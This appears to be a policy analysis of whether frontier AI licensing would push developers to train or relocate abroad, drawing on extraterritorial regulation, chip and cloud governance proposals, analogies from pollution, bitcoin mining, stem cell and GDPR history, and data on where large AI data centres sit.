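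Leicht would welcome a more modest version of this. He wants allied democracies to attract a "sizeable minority" of American developers' computing, business and government work, a goal he considers "eminently reachable". He suggests that they offer government contracts, pension fund investment and attractive corporate taxes. He also wants them to relax copyright and data-protection law enough to let developers train there at least as freely as in America. Here he concedes something to opponents of strict rules, since the proposal assumes that rules on training affect where developers put new work. He wants the allies to plan all this closely with Washington and let it set limits, so that the president would have little reason to use emergency powers.

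Energy needs may put more pressure on developers to move abroad than regulation does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a 2025 submission to the US government in which Anthropic warned that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" if the country failed to meet their energy needs.

An American licensing law that applies only to models trained in the United States could gradually cover less frontier development, even if every developer kept its headquarters in the country.

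### Countries that host only a branch

The political argument offers Britain or Canada little reassurance if the developer has only a branch office there. Neither government could freeze most of the parent company's money or hold back model weights stored in another country. The world's banks and chip manufacturers also depend less on either country than on the United States. Both governments could regulate local staff and data centres, but the parent company could respond by hiring and building elsewhere.

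The commercial argument is also weaker in such a country, because the developer's main investors, most of its chips and many of its customers are elsewhere. Leicht argues that a country can gain some leverage by hosting data centres that a developer needs, since it could shut them down if the developer broke a contract to supply its models. But the country must first attract the investment, and a strict licence could deter the developer at that stage.

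To strengthen a licensing country's position, Belfield suggests that its government could let only compliant developers assemble the huge numbers of chips a frontier training run needs. Under an international agreement, countries without a certified licensing system could not import advanced chips, so a developer could not escape a small country's licence by moving to an unregulated country. The agreement would need the support of the few countries that control the chip supply, above all the United States.

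## The case that governments can prevent relocation by extending their rules abroad

Some researchers accept that developers may move to escape a licensing law, but think the risk depends largely on what the law covers. A law that covers only training inside the country gives developers a reason to train elsewhere. Developers gain much less by moving if the law also covers models sold in the country, companies based there, or the chips they use abroad.

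### How governments and firms respond to each other

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes regulation as a game in which governments and firms take turns. The government moves first, choosing whether to regulate a technology. If it does, it usually starts with conduct inside its own borders, where its inspectors and police already work.

Firms then either comply or evade. Evasion here means moving an activity to a country with laxer rules while still hoping to serve customers in the first one, so it includes both relocation and offshore training. How hard evasion is depends on the product. A carmaker that moves its factory abroad must still bring its cars through customs, where officials can seize them, but a gambling website can serve the same customers from another country, and governments find it hard to block.

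Google evaded European copyright law in this way when it built Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where European law did not apply and where it successfully argued that the copying was fair use. Europeans could still search the results. A developer that trained a model in a permissive country and sold it at home would be doing much the same.

The government then decides whether to tolerate the evasion, enforce the law harder at home or extend it to conduct abroad. American and European competition authorities chose to extend their laws as international cartels spread, and they can now prosecute a price-fixing agreement made anywhere if it raises prices at home. The US Congress also extended its rules abroad after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. Its 2018 CLOUD Act requires American companies to hand over data covered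 by a warrant wherever they store it.

Within one country, the game can end in four ways:

- The government does not regulate, because it thinks the harm is small or that policing evasion would cost more than it is worth.
- Firms comply, because moving would cost too much or because they expect the government to extend the law if they move.
- Some firms comply and others evade, because the government cannot close every gap and accepts those that remain.
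- Firms leave the market, because the rules are very burdensome and evasion is too expensive or likely to fail.

Making evasion harder can therefore lead to compliance or, especially in a small market, to exit.

Lancieri and colleagues write that evasion is "relatively rare", even among digital firms, partly because firms know that governments can respond. They support this with examples rather than a count, and firms may also stay because complying with most rules costs them little.

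### Why most laws stop at the border

Laws that extend abroad are the exception, even though they look useful for every government. Lancieri and colleagues explain this by considering how other countries act. They argue that a government can attract firms with lax rules and gain jobs and exports while other countries bear the harm, and they cite Ireland's low taxes and light regulation as an example. If many governments extend their laws at once, firms face conflicting duties and may have to build a separate product for each region. Governments may also retaliate. Lancieri and colleagues expect one of four results.

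| Result | When it follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Countries tolerate some evasion, and firms can adapt their products cheaply | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Differences between laws are costly, and governments can settle them | Review of international mergers |
| One country's rule spreads | Firms adopt a large market's strict rule everywhere, and other countries do not object | Apple's switch to USB-C chargers |
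| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta pulling services out of China |

Scholars call the spread of strict EU rules beyond Europe the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes between firms voluntarily following those rules outside Europe and foreign governments copying them. Copying does more to prevent relocation because it leaves firms fewer lax countries to move to.

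For AI, Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmentation with occasional cooperation among friendly countries, because governments increasingly treat the technology as a matter of national security. They also expected data to replace computing power as the main constraint on developers. Developers have since ordered gigawatts of capacity, which suggests that computing power is still scarce. That scarcity makes frontier training harder to move than a website, although the finished model crosses borders as easily as a website does.

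### Rules on sales, rented computing and chips

According to Lawfare, a government could require a licence when a developer assembles its hardware, trains a model or deploys one. A requirement at any of these stages would give the government some power over work done abroad.

A government can regulate deployment by setting conditions for selling AI in its market, as the EU's AI Act does. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries also ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from places without adequate oversight. Such a ban could affect a developer that sells nothing in the regulating country but has business customers that export there. It would be hard to enforce because customs officers cannot tell from a machine part which model helped design it.

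At the training stage, a government can regulate the companies that rent out computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these companies to enforce AI rules, much as governments use banks to stop money laundering. Cloud providers would help protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, check what those customers told regulators, and cut off any customer that lacked a required licence.

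A cloud provider can detect a frontier training run without reading the customer's code. It can estimate the computation from its billing records by multiplying the number of chips rented by the rental time and the chips' speed and typical rate of use. Network traffic helps show whether the chips are working on one job. A customer could split a run of 10^26 operations equally among four providers, so that each saw only 2.5 × 10^25. The proposal therefore has providers track how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. Each would then notice that the customer was using enough chips to cross the threshold if it ran them for longer or used other providers too.

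Without access to a customer's code or data, a provider cannot yet confirm that the customer ran a required safety test. Some developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to their provider, which gives both sides a reason to hide violations. Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny in these cases. They also warn that if one country acted alone, customers and providers might move to countries with laxer rules.

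Governments could make access to chips depend on oversight. Belfield proposes doing this through a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which an international agency would check each country's oversight. He argues that chip-producing states would have no reason to supply a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, that undercut their own rules and companies.

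The agreement needs the support of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, where Belfield locates the key companies in the supply chain. A haven could not rely on a stockpile of chips for long, because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. However, he assumes that frontier training will keep requiring enormous numbers of the newest chips. Better algorithms, or ways to spread training across many sites, would weaken the agreement.

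### The case for international rules

International agreements take time and political effort, so governments have to choose where to pursue them. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to cooperate: firms' ability to seek out laxer jurisdictions, harm that crosses borders, differences in countries' capacity to regulate, and the need for compatible rules. It finds strong benefits from cooperation in several of nine policy areas, including the oversight of computing providers, but lower or mixed benefits for controlling the distribution of chips. The result for providers fits the worry about relocation, since a customer can switch to a data centre abroad without moving any equipment.

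The countries that work moves to may also need protection. The Berkman Klein Center's *Silicon Valley Effect* (2025) presents research by Chinmayi Arun, who considers relying only on domestic rules shortsighted. She argues that commercial pressure drives AI companies to "exploit and experiment on vulnerable populations" where regulation is permissive.

Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would still supervise developers, so countries with leading laboratories would not have to reveal trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Certification could require a country to restrict AI imports from uncertified countries and chip exports to them. Members of a sanctions scheme are usually tempted to leave enforcement to others, but under this plan a member that stopped enforcing the rules could lose access to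 the other members' markets. A few countries could start the scheme and admit others later.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) calls the prospect of shared global standards "dim" because of the race between the United States and China. It suggests that governments instead license private regulators, so that a company supervised by one of them could sell in every country that recognised that regulator. This would make it cheaper to comply with several countries' rules, but a developer could still train in a country that had not joined.

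### Holdouts, retaliation and rules written by incumbents

A country that stays out of an agreement becomes more attractive to developers as other countries tighten their rules. Heim and colleagues note that international banking rules work partly because most governments want to stop terrorist financing, whereas governments that doubt the dangers of AI may compete for developers by regulating lightly. Several countries are also building their own computing capacity, which could make them less interested in common rules.

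The United States might be the hardest holdout to deal with, because the chip schemes depend on it. Lancieri and colleagues wrote for ProMarket that President Trump's January 2025 order rescinding Biden-era safety measures might encourage companies to move operations to America. By June 2026 his administration had created what Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Allies would have to design their agreement around a government whose policy changed direction in less than eighteen months.

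Attempts to control conduct abroad can also provoke resistance. Belfield thinks large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent conditions on their access, and China might see the agreement as hostile. Heim and colleagues say that restricting exports could hurt American chipmakers and would work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead in chips. Reporting on foreign cloud customers could create legal problems even between allies. The EU's top court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

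Enforcement abroad is weak even when other governments do not object. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip export controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments diverted through other countries and stop banned users from renting equivalent computing power. The controls do not give officials any of these abilities. Chips could be built to help, for instance by answering a coded signal quickly enough to show that they are near their declared location. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the harder task is persuading companies such as Nvidia to adopt such features, although chipmakers would prefer one multilateral standard to many national ones.

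Careless drafting can defeat a law without any help from foreign governments. The Institute for Law & AI cites a 1992 American law on digital music recorders that left music stored on computer hard drives out of its definition of a recording. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a court found that the law didn't cover the device because it copied music from a computer. A licensing law that defined "training" or "developer" too narrowly could leave a similar gap, and companies would stand to gain far more money from finding it.

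Leading AI companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, warn that industry influence can lead regulators to put private interests ahead of public welfare. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, each of the three leading developers has recently published its own blueprint for federal legislation. If governments adopted such a blueprint internationally, a smaller competitor harmed by it would have few places to move. Companies can also use the threat of foreign competition to weaken rules. Lancieri and colleagues say that European firms did this while the EU was drafting the AI Act, and American firms did it to secure the veto of a California safety bill in 2024.

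### The questions that divide the three positions

Those who expect strict rules to drive development away, those who expect developers to stay, and those who would extend the rules abroad disagree about six factual questions.

1. How readily do firms move when a country tightens its rules? Other industries offer the longest record, but AI companies may prove more mobile. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that AI itself will give firms more choice of location by making them less dependent on specialised workers.
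2. What determines where developers train their models? If power, chips and finance matter much more than regulation, a licence will move few training runs.
3. Does the prospect of losing a large market make developers comply, or do they withhold their products?
4. Can governments control chips after export, and computing power that developers rent abroad? The chip and cloud proposals depend on this.
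5. Do ownership tests work? A rule based on the location of the ultimate parent fails if a company can cheaply move its headquarters or put its foreign work outside the parent's control.
6. Do foreign rivals gain ground when one country regulates, even if no company moves?

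## What happened when other industries faced stricter national rules

Manufacturers, bitcoin miners, stem cell researchers and app developers have faced rules that were stricter in one country or region than elsewhere. Manufacturers had decades to respond to American pollution law, while bitcoin miners in China had only weeks to respond to a ban.

### Pollution rules sent some production abroad

Opponents of environmental laws have long warned that polluting industries will move to countries with weaker rules. Economists call this the pollution haven effect, and for years they had trouble finding it. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2003) noted that numerous studies had found little evidence that environmental rules affect trade. They found that for most industries, pollution control was a small part of total costs and had no relation to trade flows. People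 who expect frontier developers to stay because compliance costs them about 1 percent make a similar argument.

In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) argued that the usual comparisons hid the effect. They studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 132 manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986. The average sector spent 1.22 percent of its value added (its sales minus what it pays for materials) on running pollution controls, and that share roughly doubled over the period. Magazine publishers spent 0.025 percent, and producers of metals such as copper spent 11.8 percent.

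Levinson and Taylor followed US sectors over time and found that net imports (imports minus exports) from Mexico and Canada grew most in the sectors whose pollution-control costs had risen most. A simple comparison between sectors had suggested that the rules did not matter, since net imports from Mexico were if anything higher in the sectors that spent least on pollution control. Levinson and Taylor's explanation is that Mexico had an advantage in labour-intensive industries, which are fairly clean.

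Even figures for a single sector can mislead, because the dirtiest producers may be the ones that leave. Suppose half of a sector makes a clean product and spends 1 percent of value added on pollution control, while the other half makes a dirty product and spends 5 percent, for an average of 3 percent. New rules double both costs, which should raise the average to 6 percent. If all production of the dirty product then moves abroad, only the clean producers remain, and the recorded average is 2 percent. A researcher would see imports rise while the measured cost of regulation fell from 3 percent to 2 percent.

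To get around this problem, Levinson and Taylor predicted each sector's costs from conditions in the states where it operated in 1977, such as local incomes and the pollution that other sectors produced. These conditions influence how strictly a state regulates, but they should not otherwise affect the sector's foreign trade. The estimates rose with this correction. For the average sector, higher pollution-control costs added $14 million a year to net imports from Mexico and $79 million to those from Canada, or about a tenth of the growth in trade over the period. For the 20 sectors whose costs rose most, a rougher calculation without the correction puts the increase due to the rules at about a quarter of the growth in trade with Mexico and half of the growth with Canada.

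The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the state-level predictors failed a standard statistical test of their validity, but the effect stayed positive when Levinson and Taylor tried other sets of predictors. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies of American trade, including theirs, that all found stricter environmental policy raised net imports.

Trade figures cannot show whether American companies had built factories abroad or foreign rivals had taken their customers. Hanna (2006), in *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI*, therefore used data on 2,235 individual American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. After Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency began classifying every county each year by whether its air met national standards. Polluting plants in counties that failed had to install expensive equipment, while similar plants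 elsewhere faced much lighter rules. This let Hanna compare companies within the same industry, and the same company before and after the counties where it operated failed.

The average level of regulation led a company to increase its foreign assets in a polluting line of business by 5.3 percent and its foreign output by about 9 percent. Hanna's published 2010 version gives the same figure for assets. The extra foreign investment equalled only about 0.6 percent of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. Large companies accounted for most of it. They seem to have expanded foreign plants they already had, since regulation did not make companies more likely to enter new countries. They also did not favour poorer countries, where environmental rules are usually weaker.

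Without controls for differences between companies, Hanna's estimate of the effect was more than twice as large, perhaps because big companies are more likely both to own a regulated plant and to invest abroad. Even the controlled estimate probably understates the effect of a uniform national rule, because manufacturers could avoid the regulation by moving to a cleaner American county, while developers under a national AI licence would have no such option. On the other hand, the study included only companies that manufactured abroad at some point in the period, and other companies would probably have responded less.

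The manufacturing evidence is mainly about offshore production, the equivalent of training AI models offshore, and it is unknown how much of this production displaced domestic production. The evidence also shows that a modest cost can move some investment. Hanna cites an estimate that environmental compliance made up about 2 percent of American manufacturers' production costs, which was roughly 12 percent of a multinational's profits. Existing foreign plants and open trade made the shift easier, and companies responded more strongly in industries where imports already had a large share of the American market. Heavy equipment made production harder to move. Hanna also cites a later version of the paper by Ederington and colleagues, which found that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs tend to be the least mobile.

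### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Like AI training, bitcoin mining uses specialised computers and a lot of electricity, so it is a closer comparison than manufacturing. Miners use the computers to compete at solving puzzles, and the winners receive new bitcoins. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track where mining happens using data from mining pools, companies that combine many miners' computing power and share out the rewards.

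Chinese bitcoin miners were used to moving before the government banned mining in June 2021. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) describes how they took their machines across the country each year to use cheap hydropower in the rainy season. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent at the start of the season to 61.1 percent at its peak. China's share of world mining had also fallen from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, so some of the shift after the ban would probably have happened without it.

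*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that global Bitcoin mining power fell by 38 percent in June 2021. It had almost fully recovered by late December (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Bitcoin mining*, 2022). The United States gained the most, with its share of world mining rising from 16.8 percent in April 2021 to 35.4 percent in August and 37.8 percent in January 2022. The recovery included new machines as well as relocated ones, so these figures do not show how much Chinese equipment went abroad.

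Kazakhstan was a less reliable destination. Its share more than doubled to 18.1 percent by August, but then the country ran short of electricity, shut down its internet for a week and raised taxes on miners. By January its share had fallen to 13.2 percent.

Many Bitcoin miners never left China. Mining pools recorded no activity there in July and August 2021, then 22.3 percent of the world total in September. Miners could hardly have found or built hidden sites on that scale within a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many had kept mining in secret, using virtual private networks to make their computers appear to be abroad. This would also explain why the data showed mining in Ireland and Germany, where the researchers knew of no significant activity. The country shares for that summer therefore overstate how much mining had moved. Many machines must still have stopped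 in June, because the fall in the world total does not depend on reported locations.

Covert Bitcoin mining has continued in China. A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) gave two estimates of China's share of global mining, 14 percent in October 2025 and 15 to 20 percent. Miners told Reuters they had returned for cheap electricity in places such as Xinjiang, which produces more than it can send elsewhere. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts China at 12.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, behind the United States at 36.7 percent and Russia at 17.2 percent. A 2025 University of Cambridge survey of 49 mining firms gave the United States a far higher share, 75.4 percent of reported activity, but people mining illegally in China are unlikely to answer a survey.

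China's ban on cryptocurrency mining caused relocation, as miners moved machines and sometimes whole businesses abroad. It also caused displacement, because every machine that stopped in China raised the earnings of miners elsewhere. The network pays out a roughly fixed number of coins however many machines compete for them.

Cryptocurrency miners could move quickly because their machines fit in shipping containers and can work anywhere with power and an internet connection. They also had a stronger reason to leave than AI developers would have under a licensing rule, because a ban left them no legal way to keep operating where they were.

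### Limits on American stem cell funding

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The rule still allowed scientists to create and study new lines with private or state money.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used citations to trace research that built on earlier discoveries, and compared American output after the 2001 stem cell policy with the level expected without it. American output fell 35 to 40 percent below that level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and researchers at elite American institutions and those with foreign collaborators drove the later recovery.

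The main effect was to move research abroad. American science lost ground for a few years, although most of the scientists stayed. Foreign collaborations partly resembled offshore AI training, because a researcher could keep an American post while a partner did the restricted part of the work in another country. Moving a laboratory and its staff was much harder than sharing a project.

Elite institutions probably coped better because they could find other funding. Frontier developers are wealthier still and do not depend on federal research grants, so a similar funding rule would hardly affect them. A licence that stopped a training run would affect them more, because they could not use private money to get around it. The stem cell case is more useful as a warning about timing, since a two-year shortfall in AI would last longer than the American lead over China that Sacks describes.

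### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations handle personal data. It covers companies outside Europe if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so compliance is largely a condition of access to the EU market.

Investors became more cautious about European start-ups after GDPR took effect. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the United States, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. The study covered only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would act. Part of the gap could also reflect a strong American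 market. If the effect lasted, it would amount to displacement, because young companies would grow faster outside Europe even though no existing company had moved.

Many app developers gave up altogether. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. They estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. This loss is broader than withholding, because an app that leaves the store is gone for users everywhere. A small developer with little revenue had no cheap way to comply and nothing to gain from moving.

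The *Los Angeles Times* and several other American newspapers blocked readers in Europe when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Microsoft extended the law's main privacy rights to its customers worldwide, an example of the Brussels effect. Facebook kept serving Europeans but reduced the law's reach over its other users. Reuters reported in April 2018 that the company would transfer responsibility for about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent. The company did this by changing its terms of service, without moving its headquarters or staff.

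### How frontier training compares

| Industry | Capital already sunk | Dependence on a few suppliers | Customers | Government's wish to keep the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluting manufacturing | Large, much of it fixed in place | Varies | Many at home, but imports can serve them | Fairly strong |
| Bitcoin mining | Moderate, mostly in movable machines | High, but China let makers keep selling machines | None needed, since the network pays miners anywhere | China wanted it gone |
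| Stem cell research | Moderate, in laboratories and staff | High for cell lines eligible for federal money | Few, since funders mattered more | Divided |
| Apps and data services | Small for most apps | High for app stores | Spread worldwide, with many in Europe | Strong, if companies complied |
| Frontier AI training | Very large, in chips, buildings and power | Very high for advanced chips | Many businesses in a few large markets | Very strong in the United States |

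Bitcoin mining is the closest comparison for a rule based on where training happens. Miners and AI developers both need cheap power and specialised chips, and both can send their product abroad as data. Some sites can serve either purpose, and Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing. The mining record suggests that if a country restricted training on its territory, developers could shift work abroad within months, provided suitable data centres were available there.

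However, AI developers would find it much harder than miners to find suitable data centres. Mining machines work independently, so their owner can scatter them among small sites and start earning as soon as each one has power. A frontier training run needs one large connected cluster. This would also make secret training harder, since the Cambridge researchers found that underground miners hid partly by keeping their operations small and dispersed. AI data centres also use electricity less flexibly. An executive at the mining-services company Luxor told Philpot that miners can switch off instantly when power is scarce, but that AI data centres cannot yet do so.

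The comparison with bitcoin mining is weakest on export and sales. Chinese miners could ship their machines abroad, whereas an American developer would face export controls. Miners can also sell bitcoin anywhere, whatever the rules in the buyer's country. Frontier developers depend on business customers in a few large markets, and would still have to meet any conditions for selling there after they moved.

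## Where frontier models have been trained and why

In late 2026, nearly all of the largest data centres were in the United States, and a developer that wanted to train a frontier model abroad would need a very large one ready there. Bitcoin miners, by contrast, could leave China within months because their machines would run almost anywhere with electricity.

Developers seldom disclose where they trained a particular model, so the best available map shows where they have enough computing power to do it. Epoch AI compiles one from satellite images, building permits and company statements. It estimates a site's power capacity from the cooling equipment or, if it knows which chips the site uses, from the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A site estimated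 at 1,037 megawatts could easily have a capacity anywhere from about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the exact ranking of the largest sites is uncertain.

### The largest sites in operation

The table lists major operating sites, mostly from Epoch AI's *Data centers* and pages on individual sites. Power includes only the electricity available to the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent, which is why OpenAI's site at Abilene can be listed as either 824 megawatts or 1.2 gigawatts. Capacity is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak computing speed.

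| Site | Main users | Chip owner | Power (MW) | Capacity (H100s) | First AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | June 2025 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | SpaceXAI | 946 to 1,246 | 1,112,000 | October 2025 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | September 2025 |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 760,000 | By February 2026 |
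| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft, possibly OpenAI | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | By November 2026 |
| Pryor, Oklahoma | Google | Google | Under 636 | 637,000 | By November 2026 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google | Google | 237 | 199,000 | By September 2026 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | Huawei | Under 636 | About 78,000 | By November 2026 |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | Alibaba | 169 | 32,000 | September 2025 |

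OpenAI and Anthropic mainly use chips that belong to other companies. The infrastructure company Crusoe built the Abilene site, and Oracle owns the chips there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* quotes an Oracle executive as saying on 10 September 2026 that six of the eight buildings had been delivered. Epoch AI estimates that the other two were running by November, but has no confirmation.

Anthropic has spread its work more widely. Its Indiana site opened with seven buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, and is part of an Amazon cluster across three states (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*). Anthropic also rents from a direct competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI arm, SpaceXAI, was formerly called xAI. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports deals with SpaceX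 worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic among that site's users, along with the coding-tool maker Cursor. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion to buy Google chips and lease them to Anthropic for sites reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The deal had not yet been confirmed as closed at the time.

Google and Meta own most of the chips at the sites they use. Epoch AI's pages on Google's data centers are the least informative about training, because *Google Omaha* describes use by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as speculative. Meta has quickly expanded Prometheus, from about 490,000 H100s in February 2026 to 760,000 in May, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*.

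The known Chinese sites are far smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's Horinger site, which uses Huawei's own chips, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Alibaba's Zhangbei site has less than 3 percent, according to Globaia's *Datacenter buildout* (2026), a copy of Epoch AI's data. It holds about 213,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips, a weaker model made for the Chinese market, and provides the equivalent of only about 190 H100s per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene. A country with plenty of electricity can therefore still be a poor place to train if developers there can't get the best chips. Some Chinese developers also rent computing power in Southeast Asia, so the sites in China don't account for all they can use.

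Mistral, the leading French developer, has no site among the world's five largest by power or capacity. On Epoch AI's map, the largest site outside the United States is DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, at 473 megawatts.

In September 2026 the map covered only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Small sites are harder to find, although Epoch AI partly compensates by including smaller ones abroad than in the United States. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses older Epoch AI data, also puts the United States far ahead. It counted 482 clusters with known locations and performance up to 2025, and found 77.6 percent of their combined performance in the United States and 10.8 percent in China. Missing sites could change those shares considerably, but another country is unlikely to have anything comparable to the American total.

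### Sites used for both training and customers

Satellite images may not show whether a data centre trains an AI model or serves it to customers, and many do both. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) describes the chips at New Carlisle as "dedicated to training and running" Claude. Developers also need chips for experiments, and they can divide a site among several jobs. The clearest statement about training concerns Colossus 1, an earlier Memphis site, which xAI and Nvidia called the largest single AI training cluster in the world when it opened in July 2024 (measuredai, *xAI's Colossus Cluster*).

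This flexibility would help a developer respond to a place-of-training rule. It could move its training runs to another country and use its American chips to answer customers' questions, without leaving any of them idle. A huge American data centre is therefore weak evidence that the training done there could not move.

The foreign site would not have to be among the world's largest, either. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has a 42-megawatt site in Norway with computing capacity equal to about 51,000 H100s. If each H100's worth of chips sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 57 days. Epoch AI says OpenAI may use the site, but labels the link speculative.

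A developer might need only two months at a site in Norway to train one model that crosses a legal threshold, but it would still need computing power for the experiments that precede that run. If it carried out those experiments in the United States and only the final run abroad, a rule covering large runs on American territory might miss the most important one.

### Announced sites and long contracts

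The five largest data centres by planned capacity on Epoch AI's list are also American. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is the largest, at 2,263 megawatts, and should be finished in 2028. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 megawatts that year, OpenAI's New Mexico site 1,750 and Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, 1,632. Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 megawatts in 2027. The list includes a planned site only if construction has started and the builders have a significant chance of finishing it.

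OpenAI's plans show that announced computing capacity can far exceed what is operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counts seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, including cooling, but only Abilene was running in April. The second Texas site still had no power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

Anthropic's filings show that a developer may be committed to its sites for two decades. By November 2026 the company had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion was due within a year of 30 September (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic secures buildings first and chips later. Its equipment leases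 from the chip company Broadcom run for five years, but some of its power and data-centre agreements run for 20. Some contracts oblige it to pay for computing power whether or not it uses it.

These obligations make relocation expensive, since Anthropic would have to keep paying for American sites after it left. They do less to discourage training abroad, because the company could still use those sites to serve customers. It might also find another tenant for them while computing power is scarce. When OpenAI abandoned an expansion at Abilene, Microsoft arranged to take a 900-megawatt site next door.

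### The Gulf as an alternative

The United Arab Emirates has the most prominent plan for a rival centre of computing power. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States unveiled the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). In this first part, called Stargate UAE, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are working with G42, the Emirati company leading the project.

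Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, but the campus depends on American technology. In return for access to that technology, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). American chip licences give Washington further influence. A developer that trained in Abu Dhabi to escape American rules would therefore still depend on the US government's goodwill.

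Only a small part of the project is ready. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete, though they may not yet contain working chips. Two hundred megawatts is less than a fifth of New Carlisle's power and 4 percent of the campus's planned power.

Even so, those two buildings could matter to a regulator. If developers filled them with chips like Abilene's and used all 200 megawatts to power computing hardware, the buildings would have the capacity of nearly 250,000 H100s. Under the same assumption as for Norway, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

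The partners have mostly described uses other than training. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the completed gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. G42's chief executive has presented AI services as a possible export business (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). Both uses involve running models for users, although the same chips could train them.

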